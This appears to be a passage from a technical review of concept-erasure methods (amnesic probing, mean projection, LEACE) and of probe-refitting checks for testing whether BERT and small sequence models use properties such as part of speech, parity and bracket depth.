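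Deleting random directions doesn't control for this problem, because random directions don't tend to align with the task's features, as the probe's direction does. Restoring the gold labels is a more relevant control, but the retraining it involves weakens it. The drop in BERT's accuracy shows that the deleted directions matter. The evidence that they matter because of part of speech comes mainly from the kinds of mistakes BERT made.

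### When no drop does not mean no use

The opposite error is also possible, and it affects the phrase-boundary result. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues applied amnesic probing to inference problems where two known features determine the answer. One is the relation between two swapped terms, such as "dog" and "animal". The other is whether the surrounding sentence preserves the direction of the inference or reverses it, as negation does. They deleted these features, separately and together, from the final activations of five BERT and RoBERTa models, and then deleted the correct answer itself.

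Deleting the answer from one RoBERTa model reduced probes' accuracy at predicting it from 78.05 to 40.56 per cent, but reduced the model's own accuracy by only 1.57 points, from 79.79 per cent. Deleting the two features together raised the model's accuracy by 0.32 points. Only one of the five models lost much accuracy when the answer was deleted, falling by 16.53 points. An unchanged score does not show that a property was unused, because that would mean most of these models answered the questions without using the answer.

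Rozanova and colleagues suspect that deleting a property with two or three labels removes too few directions from an activation that stores the same information repeatedly. But the part of the model after the deletion still scored 78 per cent. If that part were purely linear, it would itself be a linear probe for the answer, so either it uses non-linear patterns or the deletion left linear information that the new probes failed to find. Both explanations could apply to phrase boundaries in BERT, where the deletion removed 36 and 22 directions.

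They also found that when they kept only a few directions, accuracy varied widely from one random choice to another, so a single random control can mislead. As an alternative, they propose removing everything except the probe's directions. Accuracy then rose much faster with directions for the answer than with random ones, so this version detected information that the ordinary deletion had missed.

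### Deleting a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. To find out where properties matter, they deleted each one from a single layer, let the remaining layers run, and compared the loss in word-prediction accuracy with the loss from deleting random directions. They did this for the four properties that took fewer directions to delete, leaving out dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech.

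When the word was hidden, phrase starts mattered most in layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and phrase ends mattered most in layer 6. So the lack of damage at the last layer doesn't mean that BERT as a whole ignores phrase boundaries. Coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only in the last layers, so a researcher looking for the most accurate probe would have missed layer 3.

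When the word was visible, probes could read its coarse part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy from every layer, but deleting that information did the most harm in layer 11, where it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 40.99 points. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues had proposed that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers and names later, based on where probes could extract each property. Deleting information about names also did the most harm in layer 11, which fits their proposal, but the result for part of speech does not. The comparison is imperfect because they studied a larger version of BERT.

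Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, new probes on the layers above scored only 6 to 13 points less than usual. After deletions in the second part of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points less. But with the word hidden, after a deletion from layer 2, probes on all later layers scored 32.7 to 42.1 per cent, not far above the 31.76 per cent majority-class baseline. A small loss from an early deletion may therefore mean that BERT recovered the property before it was needed.

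## Repeating the BERT deletion with fewer directions removed

Elazar and colleagues deleted dependency labels by removing 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, so they could hardly distinguish the effect of losing the labels from general damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment with two methods that remove no more than one direction per label. They tested dependency labels and fine and coarse part of speech. They left out names and phrase boundaries because they could not get the original data. Phrase boundaries were the clearest case of a property that probes can detect but BERT's last layer doesn't need.

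### How 779 directions fit into 768 dimensions

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues began with the original method, repeated projection. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted a word when that word was visible, which was 94.12 per cent before any deletion.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions counted | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Property deleted | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
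| Random deletion | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |

Deleting either dependency labels or fine-grained part of speech did less damage than deleting random directions, so under Elazar and colleagues' rule, the damage is not evidence that BERT uses either property.

Fine part of speech had passed this test in the original experiment, which took 13 rounds of projection. The repetition took 17, a difference that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the probes' starting weights. The four extra rounds hardly changed the result of deleting the property, but they meant that the control removed 180 more random directions, and its accuracy fell from 56.47 to 4.86 per cent.

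The count of 779 directions comes from multiplying 19 rounds by 41 labels. Many directions overlapped, so the activations lost only 629 dimensions, whereas removing 779 random directions would remove all 768.

Removing the random directions turns every activation into a list of zeros, so BERT makes the same prediction for every token. The figure of 4.67 per cent is evidently how often that prediction is right, since both studies got the same figure with hidden words when they removed 820 or more random directions. The control for dependency labels therefore deleted everything in the activations, while the deletion it was supposed to match left some of it in place.

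### Why equal averages are enough

Repeated projection needs many rounds partly because of how it chooses its directions. It usually finds each one with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* points out that only the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction removed in each round.

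Mean projection, the method proposed there, uses every example. For two labels, it takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes, scales it to length 1, and projects out the resulting direction w:

w = (μ₁ − μ₂) / length of (μ₁ − μ₂)

One such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe word vectors to 50.6 per cent. Repeated projection took 14 rounds to match that. The single projection also changed the vectors less. For 40 randomly chosen words, it replaced 8 of their 120 nearest neighbours, while repeated projection replaced 43.

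With more than two labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take one direction per label, from the average of all other activations to the average of the activations with that label. The 41 directions for dependency labels span at most 40 dimensions, because any one of them can be calculated from the others and the label frequencies.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove why this works in *LEACE*. A linear probe cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's scores, such as cross-entropy.

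Suppose a probe computes the scores Ah + b. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group of examples is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. For the examples with label z, whose average activation is μ_z, this gives

average loss ≥ loss at Aμ_z + b

If all classes have the same average μ, the right-hand side uses the same scores, Aμ + b, for every example. These scores are a constant guess, so no linear probe can do better than the best constant guess.

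For the converse, start from the best constant guess, which gives each label a probability equal to its frequency p_z. The slope of the average cross-entropy with respect to label z's row of A is

p_z(μ − μ_z)

where μ is now the average over all activations. If any class average differs from μ, this slope is not zero, and a small change to A lowers the loss. The constant guess is therefore the best linear probe only if all the averages are equal.

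### A worked example

In a simple example, activations have two coordinates and belong to two equally common classes, whose averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Within each class, the coordinates follow independent normal distributions with variances of 4 and 0.25. The class averages are closer together on the second coordinate, but that coordinate is much less noisy.

The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance. The weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the probe points along (1, 8). Its scores average +10 for one class and −10 for the other, with a variance of 1 × 4 + 64 × 0.25 = 20. Each average is 10/√20 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations from the boundary, so the probe is right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

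Projecting out (1, 8) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (8, −1). Scores along it average +15 for one class and −15 for the other, with a variance of 256.25. The averages are still 0.94 standard deviations from the boundary, so a new probe reaches about 82.6 per cent accuracy. This is why Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the projection. In this example, a second round would remove the whole activation.

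Projecting out (2, 1), the direction of the difference between the averages, leaves only the direction (1, −2). Both classes now average 2 − 2 = 0 along it, and a linear probe scores 50 per cent. Removing one direction was enough, but it was not the direction of the most accurate probe.

### The smallest change that works

Many transformations make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the activations least. Its formula is

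r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtract the overall average μ from the activation.
2. Apply W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
3. Apply Q, which keeps only the part of the result that lies in directions correlated with the labels.
4. Undo the rescaling with W⁺.
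5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

Belrose and colleagues prove that, among all transformations of the form Ph + b that leave the activations uncorrelated with the labels, this one has the smallest mean squared change. This holds whether one measures the change by ordinary distance or by one that gives some directions more weight.

With two labels, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·d)] d

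where d is the difference between the class averages and v is the direction of a linear probe fitted by least squares. In the example, v is (1, 8) and d points along (2, 1). LEACE uses the probe's direction to determine how much to subtract and the difference between the averages to determine where to move the activation. An ordinary projection uses the same direction for both.

| Method in the example | New linear probe | Mean squared change |
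|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction (1, 8) | 82.6 | 1.85 |
| Mean projection along (2, 1) | 50.0 | 8.25 |
| LEACE | 50.0 | 6.00 |

Mean projection also sets the component along w to zero, which shifts the average activation unless that component already averages zero. LEACE leaves the average unchanged. Suppose that every activation in the example, in both classes, had an extra (20, 10) added to it. This addition carries no information about the class, but mean projection would delete it, and the mean squared change would rise from 8.25 to 508.25. For LEACE, it would stay at 6. A newly trained probe can't reveal this difference, because it can adjust its constant b. But the model's remaining layers are frozen and would receive activations far from any they normally process.

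### The results with at most one direction per label

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied both methods to BERT's last layer, again with the word visible.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions counted | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random deletion for comparison | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
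| Random deletion for comparison | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

All three properties now pass the test that two of them failed before. With LEACE, deleting dependency labels lowers accuracy by 6.9 points more than deleting random directions does. The difference is 23.1 points for fine part of speech and 3.8 points for coarse part of speech. With hidden words, accuracy was 56.98 per cent before deletion. LEACE lowered it to 48.20 per cent for dependency labels, 37.60 per cent for fine part of speech and 50.44 per cent for coarse part of speech, while no random deletion lowered it below 56.5 per cent.

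The sizes of the effects also changed, and removing dependency labels no longer causes the largest drop. The comparison with fine part of speech is fairer than before because the two deletions remove similar numbers of directions, 41 and 45. Removing fine part of speech does about twice as much damage as removing dependency labels under mean projection, and more than three times as much under LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the gap between the real and the random deletion shrank from 27.7 points in the original to 3.8 with LEACE. The 27.7-point gap must include either damage to other information or the loss of non-linear traces of part of speech that LEACE leaves in place.

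Both methods left new linear probes barely able to predict the properties. After LEACE, a probe scored 14.33 per cent on dependency labels and 16.28 per cent on fine part of speech, compared with 11.44 and 13.22 per cent for always guessing the most common label. These small margins don't contradict the theorem, because it is about loss, not accuracy, and because the class averages can differ slightly between the training and test data.

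The random control was too destructive with 779 directions, but with 41 it does almost nothing, lowering BERT's score by at most 0.41 points. Rozanova and colleagues likewise found that deleting a few random directions had no effect, so this test is easy to pass. Mean projection also changed the activations more than its control did. The average cosine similarity between an activation before and after deletion, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.80 to 0.91 for mean projection and 0.96 to 0.99 for the random directions. Random directions matched for variance, as in *Refit the Probe*, would be a better control.

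Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report one run of each experiment, though they say other runs gave similar results. Their measurements of dimensions are also approximate. After mean projection for coarse part of speech, the measured number of independent dimensions rose by 17, although a projection cannot increase the true number. They suggest that the projection removed noise, but a more likely cause is the software's cut-off for dimensions too small to count. By default, the cut-off is proportional to the size of the largest dimension, so it falls when a projection removes a large component, and the software can then count more of the small dimensions.

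### Restoring the labels, and the words BERT gets wrong

Gold-label restoration also favours the newer methods.

| Accuracy with gold labels restored | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

For dependency labels, repeated projection lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, and supplying the labels and retraining do not recover the loss, so the projection must have removed other useful information. With mean projection and LEACE, accuracy returns to just below the 97 to 98 per cent that Elazar and colleagues reached by giving the labels to an unmodified model.

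The recovery is weaker evidence of how much of the damage came from losing the labels. To add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to alter the output layer, and this alone nearly stopped it from working. After mean projection for dependency labels, the model with the altered layer predicted 0.24 per cent of words correctly before retraining, compared with 79.49 per cent for the model with the original layer. Most of the rise to 96.75 per cent therefore probably came from repairing the output layer.

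The kinds of words that BERT gets wrong are better evidence. Deleting coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 67.65 points, from 88.24 per cent, but left accuracy on verbs unchanged and raised it slightly on nouns. Repeated projection had lowered accuracy on nouns by 16.24 points and on verbs by 9.62. Removing fewer directions avoided most of the general damage but kept the errors expected from a model that has lost part-of-speech information. The samples seem small, since all the figures for determiners are multiples of 1/34, but the difference between determiners and nouns is too large to be due to sampling error. Word frequency could still explain part of that difference, as in the original experiment.

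### Deleting part of speech from other layers

Belrose and colleagues ran their own version of the BERT experiment, deleting information about 18 coarse tags from one layer at a time. Repeated projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17. After the repeated projection, a linear probe still scored above the majority-class baseline.

The two methods also gave different results for where part of speech matters. Removing it with LEACE changed BERT's accuracy little up to layer 8 and lowered it most at layer 11. With repeated projection, accuracy fell most at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had earlier used repeated projection and found the largest effect at layer 11, which matches the LEACE result but not the later run of repeated projection.

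Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also delete part of speech from every layer of larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply a transformation at the first layer, run the altered activations through the next layer, fit and apply a new transformation there, and continue through the model. This makes later layers less able to rebuild what an earlier deletion removed. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that is equivalent to mean projection for properties with two values. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

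| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues consider this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. They add that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate its importance. LEACE may overestimate it too. The last row gives the loss from ignoring the context and predicting each token by its frequency, and three of the four Pythia models they tested did worse than that after LEACE. A model that had lost only part of speech should still make some use of the context, so repeating even a minimal change at every layer seems to do considerable damage beyond removing part of speech.

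### Deleting features that merely correlate with the property

Kumar and colleagues object that probes also rely on features that merely correlate with the property. This objection does not depend on the number of directions removed. Their proof concerns probes that leave the widest possible gap between classes, and the width of that gap depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. If a task feature matches the property in just those examples, tilting the probe slightly towards that feature pushes them further from the boundary and widens the gap.

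Once the first projection has mixed the two features, further projections can't separate them. Each later round also shortens the activations, until nothing useful is left. Kumar and colleagues expect any other method based on probes to fail in similar ways.

Mean projection and LEACE have the same problem, even though they don't train a probe. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first for the task and the second for gender. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the two coordinates match in 80 per cent of examples. The average activations for the two genders are then (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). LEACE changes (1, 1) to (0.4, 0) and (1, −1) to (1.6, 0). A classifier that reads only the first coordinate gives these two examples the same score before the deletion but different scores after it.

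Deleting only the second coordinate would not have affected this classifier, but a probe could then predict gender from the first coordinate with 80 per cent accuracy. As long as the task feature correlates with the property, no erasure method, however precise, can stop a probe from predicting the property without changing that feature.

One remedy is to fit the deletion on data in which the two are independent. In the example, the class averages would then be (0, 1) and (0, −1), and LEACE would delete only the second coordinate. This matches Kumar and colleagues' negation experiment, where the classifier fell to chance only when negation and contradiction were correlated. The remedy is hardly possible for part of speech, because determiners are more common than adverbs in ordinary English. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes another option, SPLINCE, which prevents linear probes from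 detecting the property but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

Canby and colleagues reply that earlier work, including that of Kumar and colleagues, demonstrated these failures only when the goal was to stop a model from learning to use a property during later fine-tuning. Researchers who delete a property to find out whether an existing model already uses it don't retrain the model.

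The reply does not fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments. They say they kept the task classifier frozen during the deletions, and they report a version with retraining in an appendix. The frozen classifiers still lost accuracy when a property they had not been trained to use was deleted. Part of the reply still holds, because Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers trained for one task, not a pretrained language model predicting words. Canby and colleagues are also right that the evidence concerned linear deletion and might not extend to methods that change a property's value. Their own comparison of interventions includes repeated projection and another linear deletion method, RLACE, but not mean projection or LEACE. However, they accept the underlying problem. To judge each intervention, they trained separate probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe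 for one would not rely on the other.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have the same average activation but different spreads around it. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 in class A, while in class B it is −1 for two thirds of the examples and 2 for the rest. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns only to give both classes the same probability. An MLP probe can learn that values far from 0 belong to class B and score 100 per cent.

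Even a linear score can be informative here. If the classes are equally common, the rule "class B if the value is below −0.5" is right 83 per cent of the time. A random member of class B also has a lower value than a random member of class A two times out of three, which is an AUROC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns more generally that some linear scores can still be informative by this measure when the class averages are equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* finds a similar weakness in mean projection. A few outliers can pull a class average away from most of the class, and the projection then leaves the bulk of the two classes separable.

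Real activations contain such traces. After one mean projection to remove gender from GloVe vectors, a linear probe was at chance, but an MLP probe still scored 81.6 per cent.

A transformer can also use the non-linear traces of a property that LEACE leaves behind, because its layers are not linear. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent from one layer's output so thoroughly that no linear probe could beat a constant guess. After the next attention module, linear probes could read it nearly as well as if nothing had been deleted. Deleting a property from the last layer doesn't fully avoid the problem, since choosing the highest-scoring word is a non-linear step. The 3.8 points that BERT loses when LEACE deletes coarse part of speech therefore don't capture everything part of speech contributes.

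Other methods try to defeat non-linear probes as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects representations onto an adjustable number of dimensions, and the property becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain. It is then hard, again, to separate the loss of the property from the loss of everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that three kinds of non-linear probe came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority-class baseline after its method deleted gender from representations of short biographies. Classifiers could still predict the person's profession with 73 to 75 per cent accuracy. On one set of tweets, though, an MLP probe recovered the deleted property with 52.9 per cent accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3 per cent, against a baseline of 50.1 per cent.

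Even if every probe tested fails to recover a property, an untested method might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear method without wrecking the activations is infeasible, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the property could be encrypted in the activations, and a researcher would have no practical way to find it or confirm that it was gone.

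## Bracket depth and parity: refitting the probe after the ablation

Repeated projection and LEACE both aim to leave nothing that a linear probe can read. Many researchers use a simpler ablation, projecting out only the one direction their probe found and then running the model. If the model's accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that it uses the property, and if accuracy doesn't fall, that it ignores the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang tested whether this ablation removes the property by training a second probe on the ablated activations. The second probe was nearly always as accurate as the first.

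### Sequences with exact answers

Jiang trained models on sequences in which a rule gives the right answer at every position:

- Parity: the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the model has to tell whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
- Permutations: each token either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model has to give their current order, one of six.
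- Bracket depth: the input contains two kinds of bracket, and the model has to give the number still open, up to 10. For "([])" the answers are 1, 2, 1, 0.

These tasks are a good test of the method because the probe predicts the same answer that the model has to output. A model that answers correctly must have the answer in some form by its last layer, so deleting it there would hurt performance. If an ablation of the last layer does no damage, it has failed to delete the answer.

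The five small models each have four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and activations with 128 coordinates. One is a transformer, two (LSTM and GRU) are recurrent networks, and two (Mamba and Mamba-2) are state-space models, a newer design that, like recurrent networks, carries a running state along the sequence. Jiang trained each model on each task four times, from different random starting points, for a total of 60 runs. Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained language models: Pythia-160M, Mamba-130M and, for brackets only, Pythia-410M. The number in each name is the model's size in millions of parameters.

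### The refit check

The check takes one extra probe:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations of one layer and record its accuracy.
2. Project the probe's direction out of those activations.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the result, with the same settings.
4. Compare the two accuracies.

If the probe refitted after the ablation is as accurate as the old one, the property is still in the layer. In that case, the model's accuracy after the ablation can't show whether the model needs the property, because the ablation didn't remove it.

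After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba on parity, and only one had a large gap. For the transformer on brackets, the new probe scored 100 per cent, as the old one had. A probe for eleven depths depends on ten directions, but new probes recovered accuracy even when Jiang removed all ten.

Removing one direction reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third on brackets, and by between 0 and 4.9 per cent on parity and permutations. Bracket depth and parity were both still present after the ablation, so this difference does not establish the usual reading that the models use bracket depth and ignore parity.

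The parity figures are somewhat uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives different single-direction losses, 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, apparently for the same small models, and does not explain the discrepancy. The refit results don't depend on these figures.

### How one ablation can do great damage or none

Jiang explains both outcomes with an activation of two coordinates that holds the answer y twice:

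h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can still fully recover y from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model reads the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The size of the drop therefore depends only on which copy of y the model reads.

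The example assumes that the probe ignores one copy. Jiang's probes penalise large weights, so they would give two identical copies equal weight. Projecting out the resulting direction, (1, 1), would delete both copies. Real copies are seldom identical, though. In the earlier example with two noisy coordinates, the probe favoured the less noisy one, and a second probe still reached 82.6 per cent accuracy.

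Differences in scale can have the same effect. Before training a probe, Jiang rescales every coordinate to the same spread, then divides the learned weights by the original spreads to get a direction for the ablation:

w = w_rescaled / σ

Suppose the activation is (y, 3y), where y is +1 or −1. The coordinates have spreads of 1 and 3, so after rescaling both equal y, and the probe weights them equally. In the original coordinates, those weights give the direction (1, 1/3), which is parallel to (3, 1). Projecting this direction out of (1, 3) leaves (−0.8, 2.4), and projecting it out of (−1, −3) leaves (0.8, −2.4). A new probe can tell these apart perfectly.

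Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, had already used the example of two copies to explain why an intervention on BERT might wrongly suggest that the model ignores grammar. They also looked for such copies by splitting BERT's activations into two halves of 384 coordinates and estimating how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves and 2.7 for the whole activation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the second half alone contains nearly as much information about depth as the whole.

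To fix this, they hid a random share of the coordinates from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn every copy. BERT's predictions changed more when they used these probes to alter its activations than when they used ordinary ones.

### Deleting a subspace instead of a direction

To remove the remaining copies, Jiang used repeated projection, stopping when a new probe was at chance or when 100 directions were gone. The loss is measured relative to chance:

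relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The table gives averages over four runs for the two tasks on which deleting single directions had seemed harmless. The relative drop is the fraction of above-chance accuracy that the model loses. Chance is 50 per cent for parity and 16.7 per cent for permutations, so a parity model that falls from 100 to 75 per cent has a relative drop of 0.5. The last column gives the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

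| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 64.6 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
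| Permutations, Mamba | 97 | 22.2 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations, LSTM | 100 | 56.1 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, GRU | 100 | 34.9 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows the drop is between 0.78 and 0.98, whereas deleting random directions causes a drop of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the models rely heavily on representations that had looked inert. But most of these deletions were in the last layer, from which the model must produce its answer, so a large drop was expected. The result is therefore mainly a test of the two methods, and ablating a single direction failed it.

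Many of the larger deletions fail the refit check. After losing 100 directions, the LSTM gave almost random answers on parity, but a new probe still scored 85.9 per cent. The LSTM's drop therefore shows that it depends on the deleted directions, but doesn't show how it would perform without parity information. Deletion finished before the limit of 100 directions in all four runs for only three of the 15 combinations of task and small model: Mamba and Mamba-2 on parity, and Mamba-2 on permutations. The two Mamba-2 results, with drops of 0.97 and 0.98, are the cleanest evidence in the study.

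The random control is also easier to pass on parity than it looks. Removing 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, 22 per cent of any signal's squared length. This shrinks the difference between "odd" and "even" but normally doesn't reverse it, so the model can still answer correctly.

### Why 100 directions are too many for brackets

On bracket depth, every small model reached the limit of 100 deleted directions, or 78 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Deleting that many random directions is itself destructive, perhaps because the model has to distinguish eleven neighbouring values rather than two. Jiang therefore compares the models after 32 deletions.

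| Model | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | 100 probe directions | 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| LSTM | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

For the transformer, the gap between the real and the random deletion is 0.79 with 32 directions but only 0.35 with 100. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU, where deleting even 32 random directions does noticeable damage.

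None of these deletions removed bracket depth completely. Even with 100 directions deleted, new probes scored between 31 and 45 per cent, against 9 per cent for chance. The comparison at 32 directions shows that the models depend far more on the probe's directions than on random ones, but it doesn't show how well the models would do if probes could no longer recover depth at all.

### A model that still answers after the erasure

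Mamba's low average on parity comes partly from one run in which deleting 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, but the model lost no accuracy. No later layer can have rebuilt parity, because the deletion was in the last layer.

The model still gave the right answers, so parity must have survived in a form that the probes missed. The same seems to have happened to the correct answer in Rozanova and colleagues' experiment on RoBERTa. Chance accuracy from a newly trained probe is therefore good evidence that an erasure worked, but not proof.

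### Larger models and incomplete erasure

The activations of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have 768 coordinates. Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions, but probes refitted afterward fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while deleting random directions caused drops of 0.024 and 0.013. On brackets, Pythia's drop was 0.92, but random deletions caused a drop of 0.42.

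Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 0.35 for Pythia on parity and 0.40 for the small Mamba model, each from only four runs, so Jiang relies on the overall pattern rather than any single result. Pythia-410M, the largest fine-tuned model, was tested with only the simpler ablations. These models are small by current standards, and the study does not show how many directions one would need to remove from a model with thousands of coordinates.

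Jiang treats the drops after incomplete erasure as a lower bound on the drops that complete erasure would cause. Kumar and colleagues showed that a deletion can also damage features that merely correlate with the property, so the observed drops are not a lower bound on how much the model relies on the property itself.

### Checks on the measurement

An ablation can also fail because it acts on a different activation from the probe. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the previous running total separately, and the activation after the layer is their sum. Software that stores only the running total is one layer behind. In the middle of the network, the stored vector differs from the right one by 31 per cent of its length, and near either end by more than 90 per cent. Jiang blames such a mismatch for an earlier, mistaken conclusion that removing the probe's direction did little harm on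 brackets at any layer of pretrained Mamba. With the right activation, the drop in performance reached 46 per cent.

The activations also have to vary enough along the deleted direction. Dividing each coordinate by its original spread gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary, so the activations may vary little along the probe's direction. In pretrained Mamba on parity, they varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.02 per cent, although removing up to 256 directions reduced it by 89 per cent. Jiang disregards a single-direction result if the variance along the direction is less than three times that along a random direction.

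Ties between layers also made the choice of "best" layer arbitrary. On brackets, every small model's probe scored 100 per cent in two to four consecutive layers. For Mamba, two runs selected layer 2, where the relative drop was 0.12 to 0.14, and the other two selected layer 3, where it was zero. Averaging the four runs would have made a difference between layers look like a difference between trained models. Jiang now takes the earliest layer whose probe is within half a point of the best.

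### The most readable layer and the most fragile layer

A researcher looking for where a model uses a property might start with the layer where the probe is most accurate. Jiang removed the bracket probe's direction from each layer of the pretrained models in turn. The table gives the relative drops in per cent, with standard deviations for the largest.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
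|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 (98.8% accurate) | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 (98.8% accurate) | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 (99.0% accurate) | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In Pythia-160M, the probe is best at layer 11, the last one, while the ablation does the most harm at layer 7. But the probe is already close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards, so this gap is less clear than it seems. Under Jiang's rule for ties, the first fully readable layer is between 6 and 10, depending on the run, and that range includes layer 7. On parity and permutations, the probe is best and the ablation does the most harm at layer 11.

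Mamba gives the stronger evidence. Between layers 19 and 23, the damage from the ablation falls from 46.3 to 0.7 per cent, while the probe becomes slightly more accurate. A probe can therefore be almost equally accurate at two layers even when the same ablation does very different amounts of damage at each. Elazar and colleagues had also used repeated projection to find a mismatch between probe accuracy and ablation damage in BERT.

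Because Jiang removed only a single direction, the drops measure how fragile a layer is, not how much the model needs bracket depth there. In a patching test, Jiang copied Mamba's layer 22 activation at a single position from one sequence into a run on another sequence with a different answer. On parity, this restored 97.5 per cent of the difference in the score of the first sequence's answer. That activation therefore nearly determines the answer, although removing the probe's direction did almost no harm in any layer.

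### When later layers make up for an ablation

The refit check covers only the layer where the ablation took place. Later layers may rebuild the property from other tokens or from traces that a linear probe can't read. To detect this, researchers have to train new probes on those layers too, as Elazar and colleagues did when they found that part of speech became readable again in BERT. Concept scrubbing, which deletes the property at every layer, has to be fitted one layer at a time. *LEACE* warns that deletions fitted on the intact model may fail when applied together, because each one changes the activations that the next one receives.

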